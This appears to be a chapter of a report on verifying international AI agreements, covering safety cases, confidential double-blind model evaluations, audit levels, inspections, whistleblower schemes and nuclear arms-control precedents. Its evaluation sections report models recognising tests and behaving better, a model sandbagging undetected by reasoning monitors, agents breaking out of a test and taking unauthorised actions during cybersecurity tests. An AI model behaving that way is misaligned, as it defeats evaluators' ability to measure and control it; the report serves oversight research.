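They estimate that the changes would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. This excludes the cost of creating the proofs. Nobody has built the full system, and they expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months, until about mid-2029. They also list 13 open problems. The initial design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, or the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

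## How could a model be shown to be safe enough without being handed over?

Suppose Tarn has proved how it trained its new model and that this model produces the answers its customers receive. The verifier still has to find out whether the model is dangerous, and Tarn does not want to hand over a copy.

The Safety Assurance Framework proposed in Venice puts the burden of proof on the developer. If tests suggested that a model was near a red line, its developer would have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The full text, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also calls for independent auditors to get enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims before release. After release, automated checks would look for new problems and shut the model down if someone used it in conditions that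 the safety case did not cover.

Airlines, oil and gas companies and makers of medical devices already write safety cases, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification. Writing one forces a developer to explain why its test results matter and which assumptions they depend on, so critics know where to look for mistakes.

### A safety case for one red line

Suppose Tarn wants to show that its model does not cross the Beijing red line on weapons of mass destruction, as far as biological weapons are concerned. Tarn and its government first agree on how much help with designing such weapons would count as substantial. They will measure how many novices can complete a harmless laboratory project that needs similar skills. The model must not raise the success rate by more than five percentage points compared with the internet alone. Tarn then argues as follows:

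1. The model that Tarn tested is the one it will release. *Evidence:* the hashes match.
2. The model raised novices' success rate by less than five points, even with its safeguards switched off. *Evidence:* a trial.
3. The trial drew out all the help that the model can give. *Evidence:* experts tried other prompts, extra tools and further training, and got nothing better. **This is the weakest step.**
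4. The project is a good guide to the real work. *Evidence:* specialists' judgement.
5. These conclusions will stay true after release. *Evidence:* Tarn will monitor use and withdraw the model if someone finds a way to get more help from it.

Step 2 requires a large trial. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed with the internet alone and 12 of 100 succeed with the model. The difference is two points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true effect could be as high as 11 points. Tarn would need about 850 people in each group to show that the effect is below five points.

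Tarn can leave a margin for error in step 4 by choosing a project that is easier than making a weapon, since people who fail at the easier task would presumably fail at the harder one. It cannot do this in step 3, because nobody knows how much ability the testers missed. If someone found a better prompt a month later, or if the model had held back during the trial, the case would fail even though every measurement in it was correct.

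Developers of the most capable models may not be able to make this case. Several say their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. A developer in that position has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse. That is hard to defend, because participants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The developer would also have to show that nobody can steal the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

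### Testing inside protected hardware

Confidential computing could keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret by running the test in an enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into.

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried testing a model in a secure enclave without handing it over. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. Each side first supplied a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing any secrets. Both sides read and approved the program and could check the hardware's signature to confirm what the enclave would run. They then sent the real material to the enclave, which used an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud.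 The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The pilot hid the weights and the questions, but neither was really secret. It used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's tests. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The process took 28 minutes, of which computation took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

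The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a confidential test and carry it out, but not that either would trust the system with a valuable secret or that the system would withstand an attack. It also used only one AI chip, whereas in a large cluster the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test with real secrets, announced in August. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers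 themselves, so more than a pass or fail result left the enclave.

Each side also has to be sure that the other's code will not leak secrets, but the code may itself be secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave would confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work for the project, so some of Google's code went unchecked, and AVERI accepted that.

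AVERI had to trust Google in other ways. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the hardware's signature. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm that the two matched. An auditor working with a cooperative company may accept this, but a rival government probably would not.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

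An enclave can show that a particular program tested a particular model file, but not that customers' answers come from that file. The verifier would therefore also compare the file's hash with the training record and use Token-DiFR or a cryptographic proof to check a sample of customers' answers.

A model's abilities depend on the tools, instructions and computing time it gets as well as on its weights, so matching weights are not enough. Tarn could test the model without internet access and then sell it as an agent that can browse the web and run code. The test record therefore has to describe the whole set-up, and a significant change should trigger a new test.

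Checking customers' answers would also miss models that Tarn uses only internally. These can be the most dangerous, because developers often use their newest models before releasing them. After its agents broke out of a test in July, OpenAI began requiring new models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A verifier would need compute accounting to find internal models that a developer had not declared.

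### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Keeping the questions secret stops Tarn from training its model to answer them well, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research showing that leading models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance.

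Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this has already undermined some safety tests. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived people in its tests, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised them, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Claude 4.6 talked about being tested so often that Apollo decided the test results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend.

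Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure awareness. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. But Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and different wording, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's findings. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers trained one model to add optional labels called type hints to its code only when it was being evaluated, then looked for answers where it used them without mentioning a test.

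Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which recognising a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests and made other models less likely to take covert actions. In other work, the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. A verifier therefore cannot correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's safety score.

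OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are more worrying for a verifier. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra showed about half as much serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Six days after publishing this, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of test failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because it may recognise the tests. When OpenAI pushed the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the monitors that read its written reasoning did not catch it.

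Astra sandbagged under pressure from its testers, so the result does not show that it would do so on its own. But a developer that wanted to cheat on a treaty could train its model to sandbag. The test would then underestimate the model's abilities even if the enclave and the secret questions both worked perfectly.

MIRI thinks AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, though tests might catch up if an agreement slowed development. MIRI wants such an agreement, which is a reason to be cautious about its view. But Casper and Mindermann, whose contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

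### What tests can establish

Tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. In April 2026 UK AISI showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that others rely on. Although a model can hide an ability, it cannot easily fake one it lacks. Bad behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

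Good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones. If a model behaves well in 3,000 tests, a verifier can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 requests, provided that the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. At that rate, it could still misbehave about 1,000 times in a million requests. Tests are therefore better suited to showing that a model has crossed one of the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice than to justifying its release.

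Loss of control is especially hard to test for. Casper and Mindermann say that assessing it is still more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Researchers can measure abilities that might contribute to it, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers, resist being shut down or improve the software it runs on, but each result is evidence about a single ability. Casper and Mindermann judged in July 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a full loss of control. Testing one model would also miss some routes to it, such as people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents or gradually handing over economic and political decisions to AI.

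The Singapore contributors want researchers to turn red lines into measurable rules, design tests that give models fewer clues that they are being tested, and find ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. They think the basic methods for confidential testing exist. Researchers still need to work out how much access each kind of test needs, how to build efficient systems for confidential testing, and how the results should affect decisions about a model.

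Evaluators also have to keep dangerous models from escaping during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. The institute has since tightened its security. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

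### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the first two levels assume the company is not trying to deceive them. The table shows what would happen at each level if Tarn trained a dangerous model in secret and gave the auditors a weaker one. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels are based on the assumption that large investments would start soon after January 2026.

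| Level | What auditors can examine | Would they find the secret model? | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | The model's answers and the company's statements, for weeks or a few months | No | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use |
| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training records, and staff, for months | Only if Tarn serves it to customers in place of the tested one | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
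| 3: high | All models, training data and decisions, for years | Probably, if the training run was large and the monitoring works | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Very probably, even if the run was fairly small and Tarn tried to deceive them | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

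Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think an agreement between the United States and China may need the fourth, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. It depends on tamper-resistant hardware and reliable compute accounting, which are still in development. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since several million dollars a year is little compared with what leading developers spend on training.

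Even a basic audit requires the developer's cooperation. The UK institute tests models before release only if their developers agree. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners in September 2026 without first giving the institute access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Under the Venice framework, governments would make independent audits compulsory.

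## What can inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies find out?

Inspections, whistleblower programmes and interviews need almost no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be running within a year, and MIRI thinks inspections of data centres could begin almost immediately. Inspectors can establish what equipment a site contains, but they often need someone who knows what it was used for to tell them. A small and loyal group may therefore be able to hide a violation.

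### Inside a data centre

Inspectors at Tarn's data centre could count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with Tarn's declaration, and look for signs of tampering. They could also install cameras in sealed cases that would show signs of being opened, and review the recordings on site so that no video leaves the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses such cameras at nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues suggest also borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its plans, starting during construction, so that it has no hidden room for a second cluster.

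The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection. Tarn could hardly remove thousands of chips in that time without the cameras recording it, but it could easily stop a forbidden job and delete the files.

Inspectors would learn little about the computation even from a surprise visit, because chips look the same whether they are training a model or running one. Tarn's logs would show more, but Tarn writes them and could falsify them. Inspectors are therefore most useful for counting chips and for protecting other instruments, such as network taps, which prove little if the operator can route a cable around them.

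Inspectors who stayed permanently would learn more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests similarly placing auditors inside AI companies. An AI system could limit what the auditors see by reviewing the company's code and reporting only possible violations. The auditors would then have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

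Inspectors need a different legal power to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No country has used this right, so a similar right in an AI treaty might be of little use unless governments were willing to accuse one another.

### A workable whistleblower scheme

An employee who wants to report a violation needs a safe way to do it. Encrypted messages offer little protection if a camera is watching the screen or the state has broken into the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular meetings in person, which would work roughly like this at Tarn:

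1. The verifier secures an office near Tarn's.
2. Tarn regularly sends its relevant employees there. All the visits last equally long, so a visit does not mark anyone as an informer.
3. Each employee reads Tarn's declarations about his or her own work on a computer that Tarn supplies. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen.
4. The employee tells the verifier whether the declarations are accurate. He or she may describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but may not hand over weights, data or code.

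The third step helps because an employee may have evidence of a violation without knowing it. An engineer who spent March training a model would notice if the March declaration did not mention one. Tarn could leave out people who might reveal a violation, so the verifier would check the list against publications and social media.

Whistleblowers also need protection from their employer and their government. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract term that stops people from reporting violations and treat mistreating a whistleblower as a violation. Scher adds that offers of asylum may need to include the whistleblower's family.

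Rewards could follow the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, think AI may require a higher share, because employees of leading developers could be giving up very well-paid careers. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. But a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so an international scheme would need another source of money.

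Beri and Baker's 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 57% of them suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, while 27% had a financial motive, though rewards were rarely available. The cases are good evidence that some people will report wrongdoing even when they risk serious retaliation. They don't show how many others kept quiet, because the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded.

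The cases also suggest that whistleblowing may be too slow. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in total. That is far longer than the 12 months or less that a secret project needs to catch up in Gan's model.

### How many people have to know?

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who built and maintained the data centres.

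If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it is 94% when 287 people know and 18% when 20 know. If careful selection and fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report with 287 people falls to 25%. The real figure could be lower still, because people chosen for their loyalty do not decide independently, and one arrest can deter everyone else from reporting.

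Who knows about a violation depends on its type. A false declaration about a known data centre might involve only researchers and managers, while a hidden data centre also needs builders, equipment suppliers, guards and accountants. Whistleblowers could therefore help most with the clusters that satellites and power records are likely to miss, although the builders may not know what the building is for.

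Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts. People would still have to give the orders and maintain the machines. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone cheating would need someone to remove this behaviour, and that person could become a whistleblower.

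### Interviews and intelligence agencies

Interviews can produce evidence from people who would never volunteer it. If inspectors separately ask ten engineers what they worked on last spring, inconsistent details may expose a false story. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview a facility's staff.

One difficulty is deciding who else should attend an employee's interview. Scher suggests that the employee's own government might oversee it to prevent mistreatment, but the government's presence could also frighten the employee into silence. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the employee's safety.

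Lie detectors would not settle whether an employee was telling the truth. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher recommends funding research into better tests. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because of the potential for abuse. Their position seems wiser, since a government that could reliably detect lies could also use the technology on its critics.

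National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages, and look for payments for rented chips or sudden hiring, all without the other side's cooperation. But AI research is probably harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. An agency might also be unwilling to reveal its sources, and other governments might suspect it of inventing evidence, so its tips are most useful when inspectors can follow them up.

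A government could abuse any of these powers to watch political opponents, suppress lawful research or steal trade secrets. Scher considers whistleblower programmes among the least dangerous methods. Secretly recruiting researchers to test their honesty, or installing monitoring software on their computers, would need much stricter limits. The two sides could agree on a list of permitted interview questions, and employees could tell Tarn if inspectors went beyond it.

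### How nuclear inspectors combine evidence

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three streams of information the IAEA uses. Countries report their nuclear material and facilities, inspectors take their own measurements, and analysts collect news, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments. The analysts then look for contradictions between the three.

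Declarations help inspectors even when they are false, because a detailed lie gives inspectors more to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) illustrates this with Syria, which had bought large quantities of the mineral barite and said it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

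After missing Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location in a country that accepts it. Inspectors still depend mainly on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

The first arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union, in the SALT I agreements, relied on satellites and other national methods because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Under the later INF Treaty, START and New START, inspectors made 10 to 28 visits a year, depending on the treaty, and checked the declared missiles with simple tools such as tape measures. Serial numbers made it harder to swap one missile for another. A team of 30 foreign monitors lived near each of three current or former missile factories and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

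Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, while some weaker ones missed serious violations. The strongest systems' record is encouraging, but only a few countries are known to have tried to cheat them, and other violations may have gone undetected.

Reliable inspection also did not keep the treaties in force. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

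### Three inspections or seven?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban all nuclear tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors on Soviet territory.

Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, explained how the number of inspections was calculated in a letter sent as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 unexplained tremors a year, while American estimates went up to 100. Inspecting one in every five tremors meant 12 to 20 inspections a year. Better instruments allowed Dean to suggest eight to ten in late 1962.

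The Soviets said that Dean had offered two to four. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December to accept this "offer", but Dean denied having made it. The two sides had talked informally without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

By April 1963 the West was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. In a letter, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of a quota covering several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The press reported a figure of 30 inspections over seven years (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). The Soviets also wanted to fix the number before working out how inspections would operate, while the West wanted to work out the procedures first.

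If five of 60 unexplained tremors in a year had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen sites at random, three inspections would have had a 23% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have had a 47% chance. Both figures are probably too low, because inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the numbers three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Dean's calculation supports this, because no instrument could determine that one tremor in five was the right share to inspect.

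In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Ten days after the final talks began, negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them from a distance. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground testing remained legal. A similar compromise on AI might limit the number of large, visible data centres but leave their use unchecked.

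### What carries over to AI?

The methods that worked for missiles also suit chips, because chips have serial numbers and inspectors can count them. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the world's large AI data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

Software is much harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Inspectors who wipe a surface with a cloth may also find uranium particles from work that ended long before, whereas a deleted model leaves no such residue.

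AI also changes faster. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn it into a weapon. Tarn's cluster could perform 10²⁵ FLOP between two monthly inspections.

Private companies own most AI chips, whereas the missiles covered by arms control treaties belonged to the governments that signed them. Governments would therefore have to pass laws requiring these companies to admit inspectors and keep records, as they already do for the operators of nuclear plants. Krawec rates the feasibility of complete lists of a data centre's hardware as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. Krawec gives a much higher rating to a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments, since independent researchers could build one without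 anyone's permission.

Baker suggests starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand quickly if they become more worried about AI. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered most to them.

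## Would the combined system catch a determined violator?

The combined system probably would not yet catch a major government that was determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but a small and loyal group might defeat them. Combining methods is meant to help, because a violator who defeats one still faces the others.

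### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which covers all four of the verifier's tasks, so in principle any one of them would be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each job | Flaws in the chips, including any that a supplier plants |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
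| Sensors, with re-execution | Power use and timing, compared with the declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few or loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistent stories | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

They treat 15 other methods, such as satellite images and financial audits, as supplements because they are too limited or too easy to evade. Evading one can still expose a violator to a stronger method of detection. A government might hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, for example, but few companies know how to do that, and their staff could reveal the project.

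If three layers each catch half of all violations and fail independently, a violation has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of escaping all three, so together they catch 87.5%. Six such layers would catch 98%.

A shared flaw removes much of this gain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the violator can disable all three layers at once, perhaps by corrupting the trusted cluster that analyses their evidence. If each layer still catches half of violations overall, it must catch about 71% of them when the violator cannot disable the layers. The three together then catch 0.7 × (1 − 0.29³), or about 68%, of all violations. Adding more layers with the same flaw could not raise the total above 70%.

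The six layers share some weaknesses. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record. The three layers that rely on people all get weaker if few people know about the violation, and will weaken together as AI takes over engineering work. Six layers may therefore give little more protection than three independent ones.

But the layers can also strengthen each other, because defeating a technical layer requires the help of people who might reveal the violation. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

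### The easiest way to cheat

A violator will exploit the task the verifier does worst, so extra layers help only if they cover that task. Suppose three independent layers each catch half of the violations in known data centres, but only one of them also works against hidden clusters, where it catches half as well. A violator who builds a hidden cluster then has a 50% chance of being caught. A second independent layer against hidden clusters would raise that chance to 75%, while a fourth layer in the known data centres would leave it unchanged.

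This reasoning assumes that the violator cares only about avoiding detection. Baker and colleagues note that a violator might accept a higher risk of being caught if the safer route cost much more, and a hidden data centre is expensive and slow to build.

Hidden clusters are still the most likely weak point, because searches miss clusters that are small enough. Secret chip factories would also become practical if simpler chips were enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factories to be easier to find than the clusters. They do not conclude that researchers should therefore concentrate on searching, since progress there may be harder.

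A 50% chance of detection would deter cheating in Gan's example, where deterrence required 32%. It would not deter a government that valued winning at ten times what it would lose by being caught. Deterring that government would require a 91% chance of detection, which even three independent layers would not reach. All these detection rates are illustrative. Nobody has built a complete technical layer, so nobody knows how often one would catch a government.

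### Two assessments

Two long reports from July 2025 assess whether verification could work. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat each method, then for fixes. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but most of these solutions are still only proposals.

Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford, start from four pessimistic assumptions. Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Algorithms may improve rapidly. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. They report three main findings:

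1. Countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology. Some need only existing hardware. Rules on data centres would need major investment first, but could be verifiable within a few years.
2. Some activities will probably stay very hard to verify, especially the use of AI in weapons. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy to defeat it.
3. Research and policy work done now can make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

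Countries could verify some agreements today, but these are mostly about sharing or pooling resources. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could verify limits on what data centres compute at a few key sites in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. The pilots under way in 2026 cover a few servers, so most of that work remains.

The reports agree that adding separate devices to data centres is more promising in the near term than adding new features to chips, and that the devices will need a secure place to analyse the evidence. For this, Harack and colleagues want a jointly controlled data centre in a neutral country, which they admit may be impossible to build. Their two main technical schemes both depend on it, so its failure would undermine both, as with the shared flaws described above.

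Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that a state could hide a violation from everyone in the whistleblower programme, choose loyal staff or threaten workers' families. They assume that such programmes can help in open fields such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret government projects. If they are right, the layers that could be ready first are the least likely to catch a determined government.

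The two reports are not fully independent evidence where they agree, because Miles Brundage helped write both and each report thanks the other's lead author.

### How fast does a fixed threshold lose force?

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. In one of those estimates, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year.

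The table shows how long it would take a developer, at different rates of progress, to match one of today's models with a tenth or a thousandth of the compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A tenth is enough after | A thousandth is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

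Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s three months to train today. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, 10,000 would be enough in about two years, and satellites become much less likely to find a cluster below that size. Better chips also make the violation cheaper. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that AI chips provide 1.37 times as many FLOP per second per dollar each year. Together with the factor of 3 from algorithms, that divides the hardware cost of the same result by about 4.1 each year. A violation that needs $100 million of hardware today would need about $6 million in two years.

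Algorithms may not improve at the same rate for runs of every size. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20 times, or 1.35 times a year. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from one change, the switch to the Transformer design that today's language models use. Runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP are far below any proposed limit, so this is weak evidence about the limits, but it is a reason not to assume that the compute needed will keep falling by a factor of 3 each year until a home computer is enough.

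Spreading training over many sites makes each site harder to find. A cluster of 10,000 chips could become 100 sites of 100 chips, each no more conspicuous from above than an ordinary small business. Long training runs would also let a violator use fewer chips. In an unregulated industry, a very long run is pointless, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake it. If these three improve by factors of *h*, *s* and *m* a year, the longest run worth doing lasts

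*T* = 1 / (ln *h* + ln *s* + ln *m*) years.

With the current factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, *T* is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. An agreement that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile. If it froze chips and spending and slowed algorithmic improvement from 3 to 1.7 times a year, *T* would rise to about 22 months. A hidden cluster could then usefully train for nearly five times as long, so it would need about a fifth as many chips for the same total FLOP. But having to stay hidden for that long would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to expose it.

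Developers can also make a model more capable without breaking a limit on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and that giving a model more compute at inference can greatly change its risks. Inspectors could catch every violation of a training limit and still miss these changes, because the limit allows them. Rules based on the amount of compute used for inference would help for a time, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that they would lose force as algorithms improve, just as training thresholds do.

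### Could an agreement slow the erosion?

Verification is meant to give people time to prepare defences, and in the example above it would give them about two years before the violation needed only 10,000 H100s. If that were not enough, Baker and colleagues suggest extending the time with limits on making and buying chips, and perhaps on large experiments with new algorithms, though they call this option costly.

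Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily while there are only a few advanced factories. A cap would limit how many new chips a violator could divert, but it would not stop existing chips from becoming more useful as algorithms improve.

Limits on research would address that problem. Slowing algorithmic improvement from 3x to 1.7x a year would extend the two years in the example to about four. But research is much easier to hide than a chip factory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* considers a partial slowdown more realistic than the complete stop sought by the strictest treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would achieve.

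AI may also speed up the research that erodes the limits. Tadepalli models a world in which the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share rose from 0% for the slowest fifth of assumed rates of efficiency progress to 85% for the fastest fifth. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which might prevent the acceleration. If it is roughly right, however, capping chips alone might not keep a threshold useful.

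### What happens after an alarm?

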